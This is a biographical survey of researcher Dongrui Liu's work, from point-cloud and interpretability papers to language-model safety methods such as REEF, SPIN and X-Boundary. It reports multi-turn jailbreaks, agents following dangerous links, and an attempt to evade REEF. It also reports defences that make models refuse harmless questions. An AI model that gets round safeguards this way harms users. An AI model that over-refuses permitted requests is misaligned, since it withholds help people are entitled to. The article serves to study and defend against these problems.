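# Dongrui Liu: from explainable AI research to safety work at Shanghai AI Laboratory

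## Education, mentors and the move to Shanghai AI Laboratory

Dongrui Liu is a research scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute in China. Liu works on the trustworthiness of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and of agents, which are language models that act in several steps using tools such as files, browsers or e-mail. Much of this work concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Liu also studies the internals of models to find out what they have learned and why they behave as they do, a field called explainable AI or interpretability.

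Liu's own biography lists a B.Sc. from Northeastern University and a doctorate from Shanghai Jiao Tong University under Quanshi Zhang. Liu reports graduating in March 2024 and joining Shanghai AI Laboratory as a research scientist in April 2024. Liu does not specify which Northeastern University awarded the B.Sc., and universities in Shenyang, China, and Boston both use that English name. Shenyang is much more likely because every other documented step of Liu's career is in China.

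Zhang is the only person Liu names as a supervisor. In an undated biography, Zhang reports being an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and leading the Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning there. Zhang received a doctorate from the University of Tokyo in 2014 and then did postdoctoral work at the University of California, Los Angeles.

### Point clouds before explainable AI

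Liu's early papers are about point clouds, not explainable AI as a doctorate in Zhang's group might suggest. A point cloud is a set of measured points in space, such as a car's laser scanner produces. Liu published eight of these papers with both Changqing Xu and Chuanchuan Chen between 2020 and 2023, according to *Dongrui Liu*, a page of the public computer-science bibliography dblp that runs to May 2025. Robert Qiu and Lei Chu also co-wrote the two that Liu still lists.

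The first paper dates from September 2020. Neural networks could then identify the object in a point cloud with more than 92 percent accuracy on ModelNet40, a standard test set, but their accuracy fell sharply when the objects were randomly rotated. Training on rotated copies helps only partly, because there are infinitely many rotations. Other researchers had replaced the coordinates with angles and distances between neighbouring points, which lost some information about the object's shape. In *A Robust and Reliable Point Cloud Recognition Network Under Rigid Transformation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) instead gave each object its own set of axes.

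The construction is short enough to follow in full. Take the centre of the cloud, $p_b$, and draw one arrow from it to the farthest point and another to the nearest. Cross products turn those two arrows into three perpendicular axes, which, scaled to unit length, form a matrix $B$. With $P_b$ standing for the centre repeated once per point, the object's new coordinates are

$$P' = B^\top (P - P_b).$$

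When the object rotates by $R$ and shifts position, its centre, farthest point and nearest point move with it, so the axes become $RB$ and the offsets from the centre become $R(P - P_b)$. The new coordinates are $(RB)^\top R(P - P_b)$. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity, this equals $B^\top(P - P_b)$, the same as before, so the network receives the same numbers whichever way the object faces.

Each object now has its own frame, which makes it harder for a network to learn what two desks have in common. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second module that learns a further rotation into a frame shared by the whole class. The axes also depend on two individual points, so a stray measurement at the edge of an object could tilt them, although the team reports that the method held up in its robustness tests.

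A second paper addressed registration, the task of finding the rotation and shift that align one scan with another. A self-driving car can use it to match its sensor data to a stored map. The classic method alternates between pairing nearest points and solving for the movement, and it easily settles on a wrong answer if the starting guess is poor. Newer methods use a neural network to compute one overall description of each scan and compare these, but such descriptions tend to miss local detail. In *Self-Supervised Point Cloud Registration with Deep Versatile Descriptors for Intelligent Driving*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) built on the fact that every part of a rigid object undergoes the same movement. The network's descriptions of a scanned animal's head and tail, for example, should therefore change in a consistent way when the scan is moved.

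That gives a training signal that needs no human labels. Write $\psi$ for the network's description of a cloud, $W$ for the estimated movement, $X$ and $Y$ for the two scans, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ for the changes in the descriptions of two regions. The main quantity to minimise is

$$\lVert \psi(W(X)) - \psi(Y) \rVert + S(\tau_1, \tau_2).$$

The first term shrinks as the scans line up. The second, $S$, shrinks as the regions' estimates of the movement become more similar. $S$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, averaged over both directions. Liu and colleagues report better results than earlier label-free methods on one synthetic and three real-world datasets and, in some cases, better results than methods trained with labels.

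Liu and every co-author give the same address on both papers, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University laboratory for navigation and location-based services. The recognition paper lists Liu and Chen as student members of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, and Qiu as a fellow. Neither paper names a supervisor. The start date of Liu's doctorate is not public, so some of this work may belong to earlier study at the same university.

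Liu began publishing with Zhang in 2021. *Interpreting Representation Quality of DNNs for 3D Point Cloud Processing*, by Wen Shen, Qihan Ren, Liu and Zhang, was their first paper together and covers both subjects. A representation is the list of numbers by which a model encodes an input at one of its layers. In December 2021 Liu was first author of a preprint with Zhang on how simple networks learn, and in 2023 of a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, on why some interactions are harder to learn than others. An interaction is the part of a model's output that appears only when a given set of inputs is present together. Liu also continued to work on point clouds. Two of the point-cloud papers appeared in journals in 2023, and in March 2024, the month of graduation, Liu was first author and Chu last author of a preprint on scene flow, the movement of points between successive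 scans.

*MLP Can Be a Good Transformer Learner*, another paper from this period, is about the design of neural networks for images. It was a best-paper candidate at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024, Liu's first listed conference distinction. Sihao Lin led the work, and Liu was third of seven authors.

### The move to language models

Two preprints posted nine days apart in February 2024 show Liu's change of field. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for components of a language model that connect related words. The first version, dated 20 February, gives Shanghai Jiao Tong University as Liu's only affiliation. But four of the six authors, including first author Jie Ren, list Shanghai AI Laboratory as an affiliation, so Liu was already writing with people there. Zhang is not listed as an author on that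 version but is on the one published at a conference later that year.

By 29 February Liu's printed affiliation had changed to list both the laboratory and the university, in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied when during training a language model comes to represent ideas such as truth and toxicity. One of its two corresponding authors, who serve as a paper's contacts and are often senior members of the team, is Jing Shao of the laboratory. Liu therefore had a tie to the laboratory at least a month before the post began. This could have been a visiting position or an internship, but the author list does not specify the arrangement.

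After April 2024, Liu's work shifted quickly towards safety. A preprint in July covered language models' "personality" and their safety. Three more in October covered jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, recognising when one model derives from another, and conflicts between fairness and privacy. Shao was last author on all four.

### The laboratory's safety group

The laboratory's best-known safety publication carries the name of its Center for Safe and Trustworthy AI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) assessed severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models in seven areas. Liu counts that report and its later version among the main projects on the publication list, which ties Liu to the centre's work, although Liu's biography gives only the laboratory as employer.

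Chen and colleagues followed a principle that the laboratory calls the AI-45° Law, which holds that safety and capability should advance together. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, equal progress in both traces a line at 45 degrees, and a developer who makes a model much more capable without making it safer falls below that line. Despite its name, the law is a statement of what developers ought to do, and the angle isn't literal, because safety and capability have no common unit of measurement. Still, the principle sets the group apart from researchers who treat safety as a check to run once a model is finished. The subtitle of SafeWork-R1, another project on Liu's list, also refers to "coevolving" safety and intelligence.

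Shao is the colleague who appears most often beside Liu. The journalist 吕 (2026), in *从“说错话”到“做错事”，AI安全焦点正在转移* (roughly, "From saying the wrong thing to doing the wrong thing: the focus of AI safety is shifting"), calls Shao a research scientist at the laboratory, the same title as Liu's. At the forum that 吕 covered in September 2026, Shao reported that agents operating a computer fell for dangerous links during a task 50 to 80 percent of the time, and 20 to 50 percent of the time with safeguards in place. Shao also spoke about the safety of robots in indoor scenes. Liu has co-written papers on both subjects with Shao as last author.

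In this field, the last author is usually the senior researcher. Shao is last author on 15 of the 37 papers that Liu lists, and all 15 date from after Liu joined the laboratory. Shao is therefore Liu's most frequent senior co-author. Shao may also be Liu's mentor, but neither has publicly described the relationship that way.

Xia Hu appears later, as last author on both reports about AgentDoG, a safety system for agents. Liu led or co-led the project. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both Hu and Shao as contributors under Shanghai AI Laboratory, without titles. Hu's place in the author lists suggests seniority but does not establish a particular post.

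### Present role

Liu was still at the laboratory in August 2026, when *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented a guard model, a separate model that judges whether an agent's action is safe. Liu, the last and corresponding author, lists only the laboratory as an affiliation. The two first authors, Zhijie Zheng and Yu Li, each list both the laboratory and a university.

*StepGuard* is one of four papers by Liu at EMNLP 2026, a large conference on language technology. The *Dongrui Liu* author page in the ACL Anthology, the archive of the field's main conferences, lists three of them in the main proceedings and one in the companion volume, Findings. Of the other two main papers, one is about malicious influence that spreads between agents and the other is about choosing training data. The Findings paper is about how agents decide when to use a tool. Shao is last author on the three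 papers other than *StepGuard*.

Liu is the last-listed author on *StepGuard*, which is a fairly new position for Liu. None of Liu's papers in dblp from 2020 to May 2025 list Liu last. In 2026 Liu was also listed last on a paper about combining models at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and on ATBench, a test set for agent safety. This fits someone who has begun to direct other people's projects, as does Liu's other public activity. As of mid-2026 Liu was recruiting full-time researchers, interns and joint doctoral students, with the doctoral places shared with Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan and other universities. Liu also lists twelve invited talks and lectures between October 2025 and May 2026, most of them at Chinese universities and two at the technology companies Tencent and Alibaba.

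Liu's main award so far is a 2025 ACL Outstanding Paper Award for the work on multi-turn jailbreaks, on which Liu was third of ten authors. By Liu's figures, the award goes to the top 0.3 percent of papers. Liu's other honours are a National Scholarship and an outstanding-graduate award from Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

### How to read the author lists

Few of these papers have small teams, and Liu's share in them is hard to judge from the author line alone. Liu's publication list uses a dagger for corresponding author and a star for "equal contribution or project lead", without separating those two roles. Liu's name has a star on 14 of the 37 papers and a dagger on eight. The list marks nobody else, even though equal contribution takes at least two people, so only the notes on the paper itself can settle what a given star means. On *StepGuard*, for example, Zheng and colleagues use the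 star only for the two first authors' equal contribution and give Liu the dagger.

The dblp bibliography also lists three papers from 2017 under the name Dongrui Liu, on network traffic, cloud computing and duplicated program code. These are probably by other people with the same name, since they share no co-authors or subjects with the papers from 2020 onwards.

Some titles and method names also changed between versions. The 2020 point-cloud preprint was first titled *A Self Contour-based Rotation and Translation-Invariant Transformation for Point Clouds Recognition* and had its present title by the time it appeared in a journal in 2022. The same five authors called their method DEAN in the preprint on fairness and privacy and SPIN in the version that ACL published. Liu's own list still uses DEAN.

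## Doctoral research on what neural networks learn

A neural network that recognises a dog in a photograph computes its answer from millions of learned numbers, and people can work out almost nothing about the reasons for the answer by reading them. Zhang's group asks whether people could split such an answer into a small number of patterns and inspect those instead. One pattern might be "nose, tongue and cheek all visible", which would add to the network's score for "dog". Liu co-wrote three NeurIPS papers with Zhang in this line of work, in 2021, 2023 and 2024.

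### Splitting an output into interactions

The method starts by masking parts of the input, which means replacing them with neutral values. The inputs might be words in a sentence or patches of an image. Write $v(T)$ for the network's output when only the inputs in the set $T$ stay unmasked. This output is a single number, usually the log odds that the network gives to the correct answer. The interaction of a set $S$ is

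$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of inputs in $S$. The quantity comes from game theory, where John Harsanyi introduced it in 1963, and it also goes by the name Harsanyi dividend.

For example, a sentence of two words, $a$ and $b$, might have $v(\varnothing)=0$, $v(a)=1$, $v(b)=2$ and $v(a,b)=5$. The words contribute 1 and 2 on their own, and their joint interaction is $5-1-2+0=2$, the part of the output that appears only when both words are present. The interactions 0, 1, 2 and 2 add up to the full output of 5.

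The interactions among $n$ inputs always sum to the network's output on the complete input. In that sum, each $v(T)$ occurs once for every set that contains $T$, with alternating signs. Its total coefficient is $(1-1)^{n-|T|}$, which is zero unless $T$ is the complete input. By the same reasoning, the output on any masked version of the input equals the sum of the interactions among the unmasked inputs.

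### The 2021 study of point-cloud networks

The first of the three papers, *Interpreting Representation Quality of DNNs for 3D Point Cloud Processing* (2021), used a different measure of interaction. Shen, Ren and colleagues examined five standard networks that classify point clouds: PointNet, PointNet++, PointConv, DGCNN and a simplified DGCNN called GCNN. They divided each object into 32 regions and estimated each region's Shapley value, its average contribution to the output across all combinations of the other regions. They then rotated the object by up to 45 degrees around each axis and measured how much each region's value varied, as a share of the total. They did the same for shifts, changes of size and small changes to local shape.

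All five networks were more sensitive to an object's orientation than to its shape. A good network should respond far more to shape, because an upside-down chair is still a chair. On ModelNet10, a set of household objects, the networks' average sensitivity to rotation was between 0.145 and 0.174, against at most 0.054 for size and 0.029 for local shape. The most sensitive regions were usually at edges and corners, and the networks also gave these regions a lot of weight.

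Shen and colleagues also retrained GCNN on the rotations and shifts that caused it the most errors, a technique called adversarial training. Its rotation sensitivity fell from 0.174 to 0.034, but its accuracy also fell, from 95.1 to 91.0 percent. Redesigning networks to be insensitive to rotation worked better, with scores of 0.002 for PointNet++ and 0.010 for DGCNN. Liu's 2020 method, which gives each object its own axes, has the same aim.

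The team measured the interaction between two regions as the extra effect of their appearing together, averaged over backgrounds of $m$ other regions. The standard networks relied mostly on interactions that arose when very few other regions were present, which suggests that they picked up local detail and little of an object's overall structure. Liu's next paper with Zhang showed that this pairwise measure is a weighted sum of the Harsanyi interactions defined above.

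### Why complex interactions are harder to learn

Researchers had often observed that networks learn simple things before complicated ones, but they had no agreed definition of "simple". *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts* (2023), on which Liu and Huiqi Deng were joint first authors with other colleagues contributing, proposed defining the complexity of an interaction as its order, the number of inputs in its set. This differs from complexity as people experience it. A large ball is no harder for a person to recognise than a small one, but a network may have to check many more pixels to confirm that the large one has a single colour.

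The argument begins with the fact that no two pictures of a cat are the same. Liu and colleagues represented this variety by adding small random noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every input. They then wrote $I(S)$ as a Taylor series, a sum of products of powers of the inputs. The simplest term contains one factor for each input in $S$, of the form $1+\epsilon_i/\tau$, where $\epsilon_i$ is the noise on that input and $\tau$ is the distance by which masking moves it. Each factor has an average of 1 and a mean square of $1+(\sigma/\tau)^2$. Because the noises are independent, the mean squares multiply, and the variance of the whole term is

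$$\left(1+\left(\frac{\sigma}{\tau}\right)^2\right)^{|S|}-1.$$

This grows with the number of inputs, so larger patterns are less stable.

To show why instability would make an interaction hard to learn, the team treated the network's output as a weighted sum of switches, one per interaction. Each switch is on when its interaction's pattern is present. In a toy version, the switches vary independently, and switch $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $s_i^2$. The weights that best fit a fixed target are then proportional to $\mu_i/s_i^2$. If two switches have the same mean but one has four times the variance, it gets a quarter of the other's weight. High-order interactions are less stable, so the network should learn them more weakly.

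The toy version differs greatly from a real network. The switches cannot be independent, because the pattern $\{a,b\}$ is present whenever $\{a,b,c\}$ is. The toy version also gives the best final weights but not how quickly a network reaches them, so the claim that networks learn simple patterns first needs experiments.

Liu and colleagues ran these on eight networks. Six classified small images from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and two worked on tables of census and television-news data. The team trained each network for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. They divided every image into 64 patches, picked 12 at random as the inputs and masked the other 52, which gave 4,096 possible sets of inputs per image. They used 100 images from each collection and five draws of noise per image.

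The results, reported as curves, mostly agree with the theory. The variance of interactions rose roughly exponentially with their order. Low-order interactions had more consistent effects across examples of the same category than high-order ones did. They also usually came close to their final values in earlier epochs, which is the most direct evidence about learning speed. They changed less under adversarial attacks that altered each pixel by up to 16/255 of its range to mislead the network.

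Part of the match is weaker than it looks, because the simplest term cannot explain an exponential rise. The image experiments used $\sigma=0.02$ and $\tau=2$, and with those values the formula gives a variance of 0.0001 for one input and about 0.0012 for twelve, which is nearly proportional growth. A more likely cause is the definition of an interaction, which adds and subtracts $2^{|S|}$ separate outputs. If each output has a small independent error, the variance of the total doubles with every extra input, whatever the network has learned. Some of the instability of complex interactions may therefore come from how the team measured them, and the same effect could make them appear to settle later in training.

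### How interactions change during training

That doubling is central to the third paper, *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), on which Liu was fifth of six authors. Zhang and others had already noticed that interactions develop in two phases. An untrained network has mostly medium-order interactions, which are random. Training first removes these and builds up low-order ones, then adds interactions of increasing order. The paper aims to derive this pattern mathematically.

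They assumed that a network in training behaves like the finished network with noise on its parameters, and that this noise gradually fades. Write $y_S$ for the finished network's output when only $S$ is unmasked, and $w_T$ for the current strength of interaction $T$. Under their assumptions, the network at any moment minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\big(y_S-\sum_{T\subseteq S}w_T\big)^2\Big]+\sigma^2\sum_T 2^{|T|}w_T^2,$$

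where $\sigma^2$ is now the level of the fading noise. The first term rewards a good fit. The second is a penalty that doubles with each input added to a pattern, so while the noise is strong only simple interactions are worth having. As it fades, more complex ones enter, and at zero noise the solution is exactly the finished network's set of interactions.

The predicted mix of interaction orders closely matched the measured mix in networks for images, text and point clouds. But Ren and colleagues took the final interactions from the trained network and chose, for each epoch, the noise level that fitted best. The theory therefore explains the sequence in which interactions appear, but it can't be used to predict when they will appear or what a new network will learn.

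The second phase began at about the time the gap between the networks' errors on training data and on new data started to widen. Such a gap is the usual sign of overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, which Liu also co-wrote, had already linked complex interactions to poor generalisation. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026), Zhang, Ren and Lou trained two copies of an image network on separate halves of a dataset and checked which of the first copy's interactions also appeared in the second. More than 70 percent of the first-order effect reappeared, but only about 33 percent of the sixth-order effect. Ren and colleagues suggest watching for a rise in high-order interactions on individual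 examples and stopping training on those examples when it occurs.

### Do networks really use these patterns?

Interactions add up to a network's output because of an algebraic identity that would hold even for a table of random numbers, so the sum is no evidence that the network works by combining them. The group's 2023 paper *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* acknowledged that the formula alone gave too little support for the claim that networks learn symbolic concepts. Interactions also depend only on outputs, so the method cannot distinguish between two networks that produce the same outputs through different internal computations.

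The group instead bases its case on two findings, that few interactions are large and that the large ones recur. Zhang and colleagues tested image, language and point-cloud networks with nine or ten inputs per example. They also allowed "OR" interactions, which count when at least one input in the set is present, making 2,048 possible effects for ten inputs. On average, between 10 and 79 of these were large, depending on the network. The 100 largest were enough to reproduce the outputs on all masked versions with an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match.

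Some of this scarcity comes from the method. There are twice as many possible effects as masked outputs to explain, and the team chooses the solution whose effects have the smallest total size, which favours solutions with few large effects. In *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), a similar procedure gave sparser results than the original Harsanyi formula. Still, no such procedure could compress 1,024 unrelated numbers into 100 terms with so little error, so the networks' outputs must have considerable structure.

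In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) proved that a network must have few large interactions if it has none above a certain order, it becomes more confident as more of the input is visible, and its confidence doesn't collapse when part of the input is hidden. The first condition rules out the most complex interactions by assumption. The other two describe how outputs respond to masking, not what happens inside the network. Sparsity may therefore show only that a network responds smoothly to missing information, not that it reasons in separate patterns.

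The recurrence of interactions across inputs and networks is better evidence, though partial. For 50 photographs of people wearing glasses, a list of 100 interactions covered 83 percent of the large interactions in an average picture. For 100 point clouds of motorbikes, the figure was 69 percent. Zhang and colleagues also compared two pairs of language models and found many shared interactions, especially those of one or two inputs. In the experiment with two halves of a dataset, however, only 43 percent of the positive effect and 32 percent of the negative effect carried over, so much of what the method extracts is particular to one network.

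The result also depends on how inputs are masked. If a different neutral value raised $v(a)$ from 1 to 3 in the two-word example, the joint interaction would drop from 2 to 0 and the pattern would disappear, even though the network and the sentence were the same. The 2021 study masked a region by moving its points to the centre of the object, while the 2023 paper shifted each input by a fixed distance. Zhang's group has responded with a method for learning suitable neutral values, which makes the choice less arbitrary but does not eliminate it.

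The most practical limit is the amount of computation. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, 20 have more than a million, and the 64 patches of one image in Liu's experiments have about 18 billion billion. Researchers therefore select about a dozen inputs and hold the rest fixed, so the explanation covers only the selected inputs. A later paper that Liu co-wrote applies the formula to components of a language model called attention heads instead of to inputs.

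Published criticism of explaining networks after the fact applies to many methods besides this one. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that inaccurate explanations are dangerous where the stakes are high, and that people should use models they can understand from the start. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues called after-the-fact explanations a "false hope" for medical decisions. In their paper on training, Ren and colleagues cite both and accept that a simple model can match a network's outputs without using the same reasoning. They reply that interactions do more than match outputs, because there are few of them, they recur across examples, and a given interaction tends to push different examples towards the same category. This answers the charge that the patterns are arbitrary, but not Rudin's argument for using understandable models from the start. Zhang and colleagues now claim more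 modestly that interactions are one useful way to describe a network and are not fully equivalent to the function it computes.

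## Finding and changing safety-related features inside language models

Liu's doctoral papers explained networks mostly from their outputs. The two papers from February 2024 instead examined the internals of a language model, as did most of the safety methods Liu later worked on at Shanghai AI Laboratory.

The first was about attention heads, the components of a language model that pick out earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass on information from them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) described heads that continue repeated text. If "The cat sat on the mat" has already appeared, these heads make "sat" more likely after the next "The cat". Ren and colleagues, including Liu, who was fourth of seven authors on the published version, looked for heads that link words by meaning. When such a head attends to "pen", it makes a related word such as "writing" more likely.

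They tested InternLM2-1.8B, a small open model from early 2024 with 384 attention heads, on 1,000 paragraphs with annotated relations. For each head, they measured how much it raised the probability of earlier tokens and what share of that increase went to the related token. For grammatical subjects and objects, the share came close to 0.3 in some heads, but it stayed below 0.1 when the team substituted an arbitrary word. Seven relations of meaning, such as "part of" and "used for", each involved between 5 and 15 heads.

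Ren and colleagues then asked whether these heads help with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In one toy task, the model is given lines such as "apple, January: 0" and "April, orange: 1" and must infer that the label depends on whether the fruit comes first. In copies saved during training, earlier text improved the model's predictions from the start, but the model began to follow the format of the examples only after about 1.6 billion tokens and to find the rule after about 4 billion. The meaning-linking heads mostly appeared at about the same time as this last ability, and the team infers they play a crucial role in it.

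Timing alone is weak evidence, since both could result from some other change in the model. Switching heads off is a better test. When Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) switched off ordinary induction heads in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word, so other heads must carry meaning separately. This supports the earlier paper only indirectly, because Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy whole words, not heads that link related words.

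### What a probe can show

The second paper used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's representations. To build one for truth, a researcher feeds the model true and false statements, records the representation of each statement's last token, and finds the weighted sum of the numbers in these representations that best separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new statements, the representations contain information about truth in a form that is easy to extract.

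A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects. The researcher chose the labels and trained the probe, and the model's later layers may not use the difference that the probe picks up. Similarly, an expert might be able to tell from a letter that the writer was left-handed, but this doesn't affect anyone who acts on what the letter says.

Qian and colleagues, with Liu fourth of eight authors, applied probes to 360 saved copies of a seven-billion-parameter model from the open LLM360 project. Each copy has 32 layers, so they used 11,520 probes for each of five properties: reliability, toxicity, privacy, fairness and robustness. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers. It rose early in training and then fluctuated, so the information was available long before training ended. Some of the tests were narrower than their names suggest. The "robustness" probe was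 tested only on detecting sentences in which the team had changed the case of 5 percent of the letters, so its accuracy is little evidence of how well a model copes with typing errors.

The team also tested whether the information could change the model's behaviour. They subtracted the average representation of bad examples from that of good ones to get a direction $v$, and then added a multiple of it to the model's representation $h$ at one layer as it wrote:

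$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Pushing the finished chat model along a direction taken from a copy halfway through training raised its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 39 to 73 percent. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 36.6 to 33.6 percent, and in a separate toxicity test, very strong pushes produced repetition or gibberish. This technique, called steering, gives stronger evidence than a probe because it intervenes in the model, but it shows only how the model responds to a push, which may differ from how it normally generates text.

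### REEF: does one model derive from another?

Some developers have adapted someone else's model and presented it as their own. Comparing the two models' weights can expose this, but heavily retraining the model or reshuffling its weights can make the comparison fail. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the models' representations instead. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Liu, listed second of seven authors, shared first authorship with Jie Zhang.

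The team first trained a probe on the 18th layer of Llama-2-7B. It was about 80 percent accurate on models derived from Llama-2-7B and about 50 percent, no better than guessing, on unrelated ones. But a probe works only on representations of a fixed length, so it fails if someone makes the model smaller. It also fails if someone reorders the numbers in the representations.

REEF avoids both problems. It takes the same 200 or so statements for both models and records their representations at one layer. This gives a matrix $X$ for the suspect and $Y$ for the possible parent, with one row per statement. The next step is to compute $K_X = XX^\top$ and $K_Y = YY^\top$, which are tables of how similarly each model encodes every pair of statements. The score, called centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures how well the two tables agree:

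$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,X)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Y)}},\qquad \mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_Y H)}{(m-1)^2}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of statements, $H$ is a matrix that subtracts averages, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is a standard measure of statistical dependence. The score runs from 0 to 1.

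Both tables have $m$ rows and $m$ columns however long the representations are, so the models can differ in size. Reordering the columns of $X$ means multiplying it by a permutation matrix $P$, and $XP(XP)^\top = XPP^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, so the table stays the same. Multiplying $X$ by a constant multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the fraction stays the same.

In tests on models from 2023 and 2024, REEF gave those derived from Llama-2-7B an average score of 0.96 across layers, against 0.24 for unrelated models. A version retrained on 700 billion further tokens still scored 0.996 at layer 18, compared with 0.23 from one method based on weights. The results were less clear for a model that combined three parents, which scored 0.9996 with Llama-2-7B but only 0.67 and 0.62 with the other two. Zhang and colleagues count the two lower scores as successes, although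 they are roughly midway between the usual scores for related and unrelated models. The team also tried to evade REEF by training a model to move its representations away from its parent's, but the training ruined the model.

The formula gives the same score if $X$ and $Y$ are swapped, so REEF cannot tell which of two related models is the parent, or whether they are siblings. In September 2026, *Beyond QA Matching* tested REEF on 22 suspect models, with close relatives of the true parent among the candidates. REEF ranked the right parent first for 15 of them and in the top three for 21. It appears to be better at identifying a model's family than its exact parent. It also needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on a model that a company offers only through a website.

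### SPIN: removing weights that fairness and privacy share

In *The Tug of War Within*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on a few thousand examples to protect private information became worse at avoiding unfair or discriminatory answers. They suspected that some parts of a model serve both purposes, so training for one disturbs the other. They proposed SPIN, originally called DEAN, as a remedy. ACL published the paper in 2025, with Liu again a joint first author, listed second.

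SPIN takes a model and three sets of questions with answers, on fairness, privacy and general subjects. For each weight $w$ it estimates an importance score,

$$I(w)=\mathbb{E}\left|\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|,$$

where $L$ measures how poorly the model predicts the given answers and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples. This approximates the change in $L$ if $w$ became zero. SPIN then lists the highest-scoring weights for fairness and for privacy, keeps those on both lists, drops any that matter for general ability, and sets the rest to zero. The result is an edited model that has had no further training. The paper calls these weights "neurons", although each is a single entry in a matrix. Very short lists worked best, at about one weight in a million, or some 7,000 in a seven-billion-parameter model.

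This paper defines "awareness" as the share of test questions that a model handles appropriately, as judged by another model. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, released in 2024, SPIN raised fairness awareness from 0.668 to 0.750 and privacy awareness from 0.741 to 0.845. The widely quoted gains of 12.2 and 14.0 percent are relative to the starting scores. Ordinary fine-tuning on equal amounts of fairness and privacy data raised privacy to 0.790 but cut fairness to 0.542. SPIN also improved both scores on three models from 2023, though fairness on Mistral-7B rose by only about one percentage point. Scores on nine tests of general ability hardly changed.

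Why this works is harder to explain. The team theorises that removing what two signals share reduces their mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one helps predict the other. Using HSIC, the quantity REEF is based on, they found such a reduction in all four models. But two signals can become more independent without either behaviour improving. The importance score also doesn't account for sign, so it can't distinguish a weight that supports fair answers from one that hinders them. Zeroing random weights did not help, which at least shows that the choice of weights matters.

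Part of the gain may come from the edited model refusing more requests. Qian and colleagues report that it used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often. Refusing more improves a model's results on questions it ought to refuse, but the nine general tests do not measure how often it also refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (over-refusal).

### X-Boundary: blocking harmful answers with fewer false alarms

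X-Boundary, a defence against jailbreaks spread over several turns, mainly addresses over-refusal, the refusal of harmless questions. Liu's award-winning ACL paper found that safety training missed harmful aims spread over a harmless-looking conversation, and that broader training data helped but made models somewhat less useful, according to its abstract. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used conversations from that work to compare existing defences and found that all of them made models refuse harmless questions more often, such as one about the effects of methamphetamine on the body. Lu and Liu were joint first authors of the five-author paper, published in Findings of EMNLP 2025.

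The team found that the representations of such borderline questions lay among those of harmful ones, so a defence that disrupted the second also disrupted the first. X-Boundary retrains the model with three kinds of example: harmful questions with harmful answers, borderline questions with helpful answers, and refusals. Ordinary safe conversations are included to preserve the model's other behaviour. Training minimises a weighted sum of three averages:

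$$L_e=\overline{\max(0,\cos(h',h))},\quad L_s=\overline{\max(0,\cos(r',b))},\quad L_r=\overline{\lVert s'-s\rVert}.$$

Primed symbols are representations in the model being trained, and unprimed symbols are representations in the original model. The first term erases harmful content by making its representation $h'$ orthogonal to the original $h$. The second separates refusals $r'$ from borderline material $b$. It uses refusals because harmful representations mostly end up near them after erasure. The third keeps the representations that should be preserved, $s'$, close to their original values.

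All three terms operate together, so separation is not a distinct first stage. Erasing and separating are weighted more heavily early in training, and keeping is weighted more heavily later. The separating and keeping terms conflict slightly, because what the keeping term is meant to hold in place includes refusals, which the separating term moves.

The closest competing method is circuit breaking, which erases harmful representations but doesn't use the separation term. The table compares the two methods on models released between late 2023 and late 2024. The attack success figures are for the jailbreak method from the award-winning paper, and the over-refusal figures are averages of four tests.

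| Model | Attack success: original | Circuit breaking | X-Boundary | Over-refusal: original | Circuit breaking | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% | 9.4% | 34.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0% | 15.5% | 17.5% | 8.2% | 31.1% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | 12.1% | 45.6% | 19.8% |
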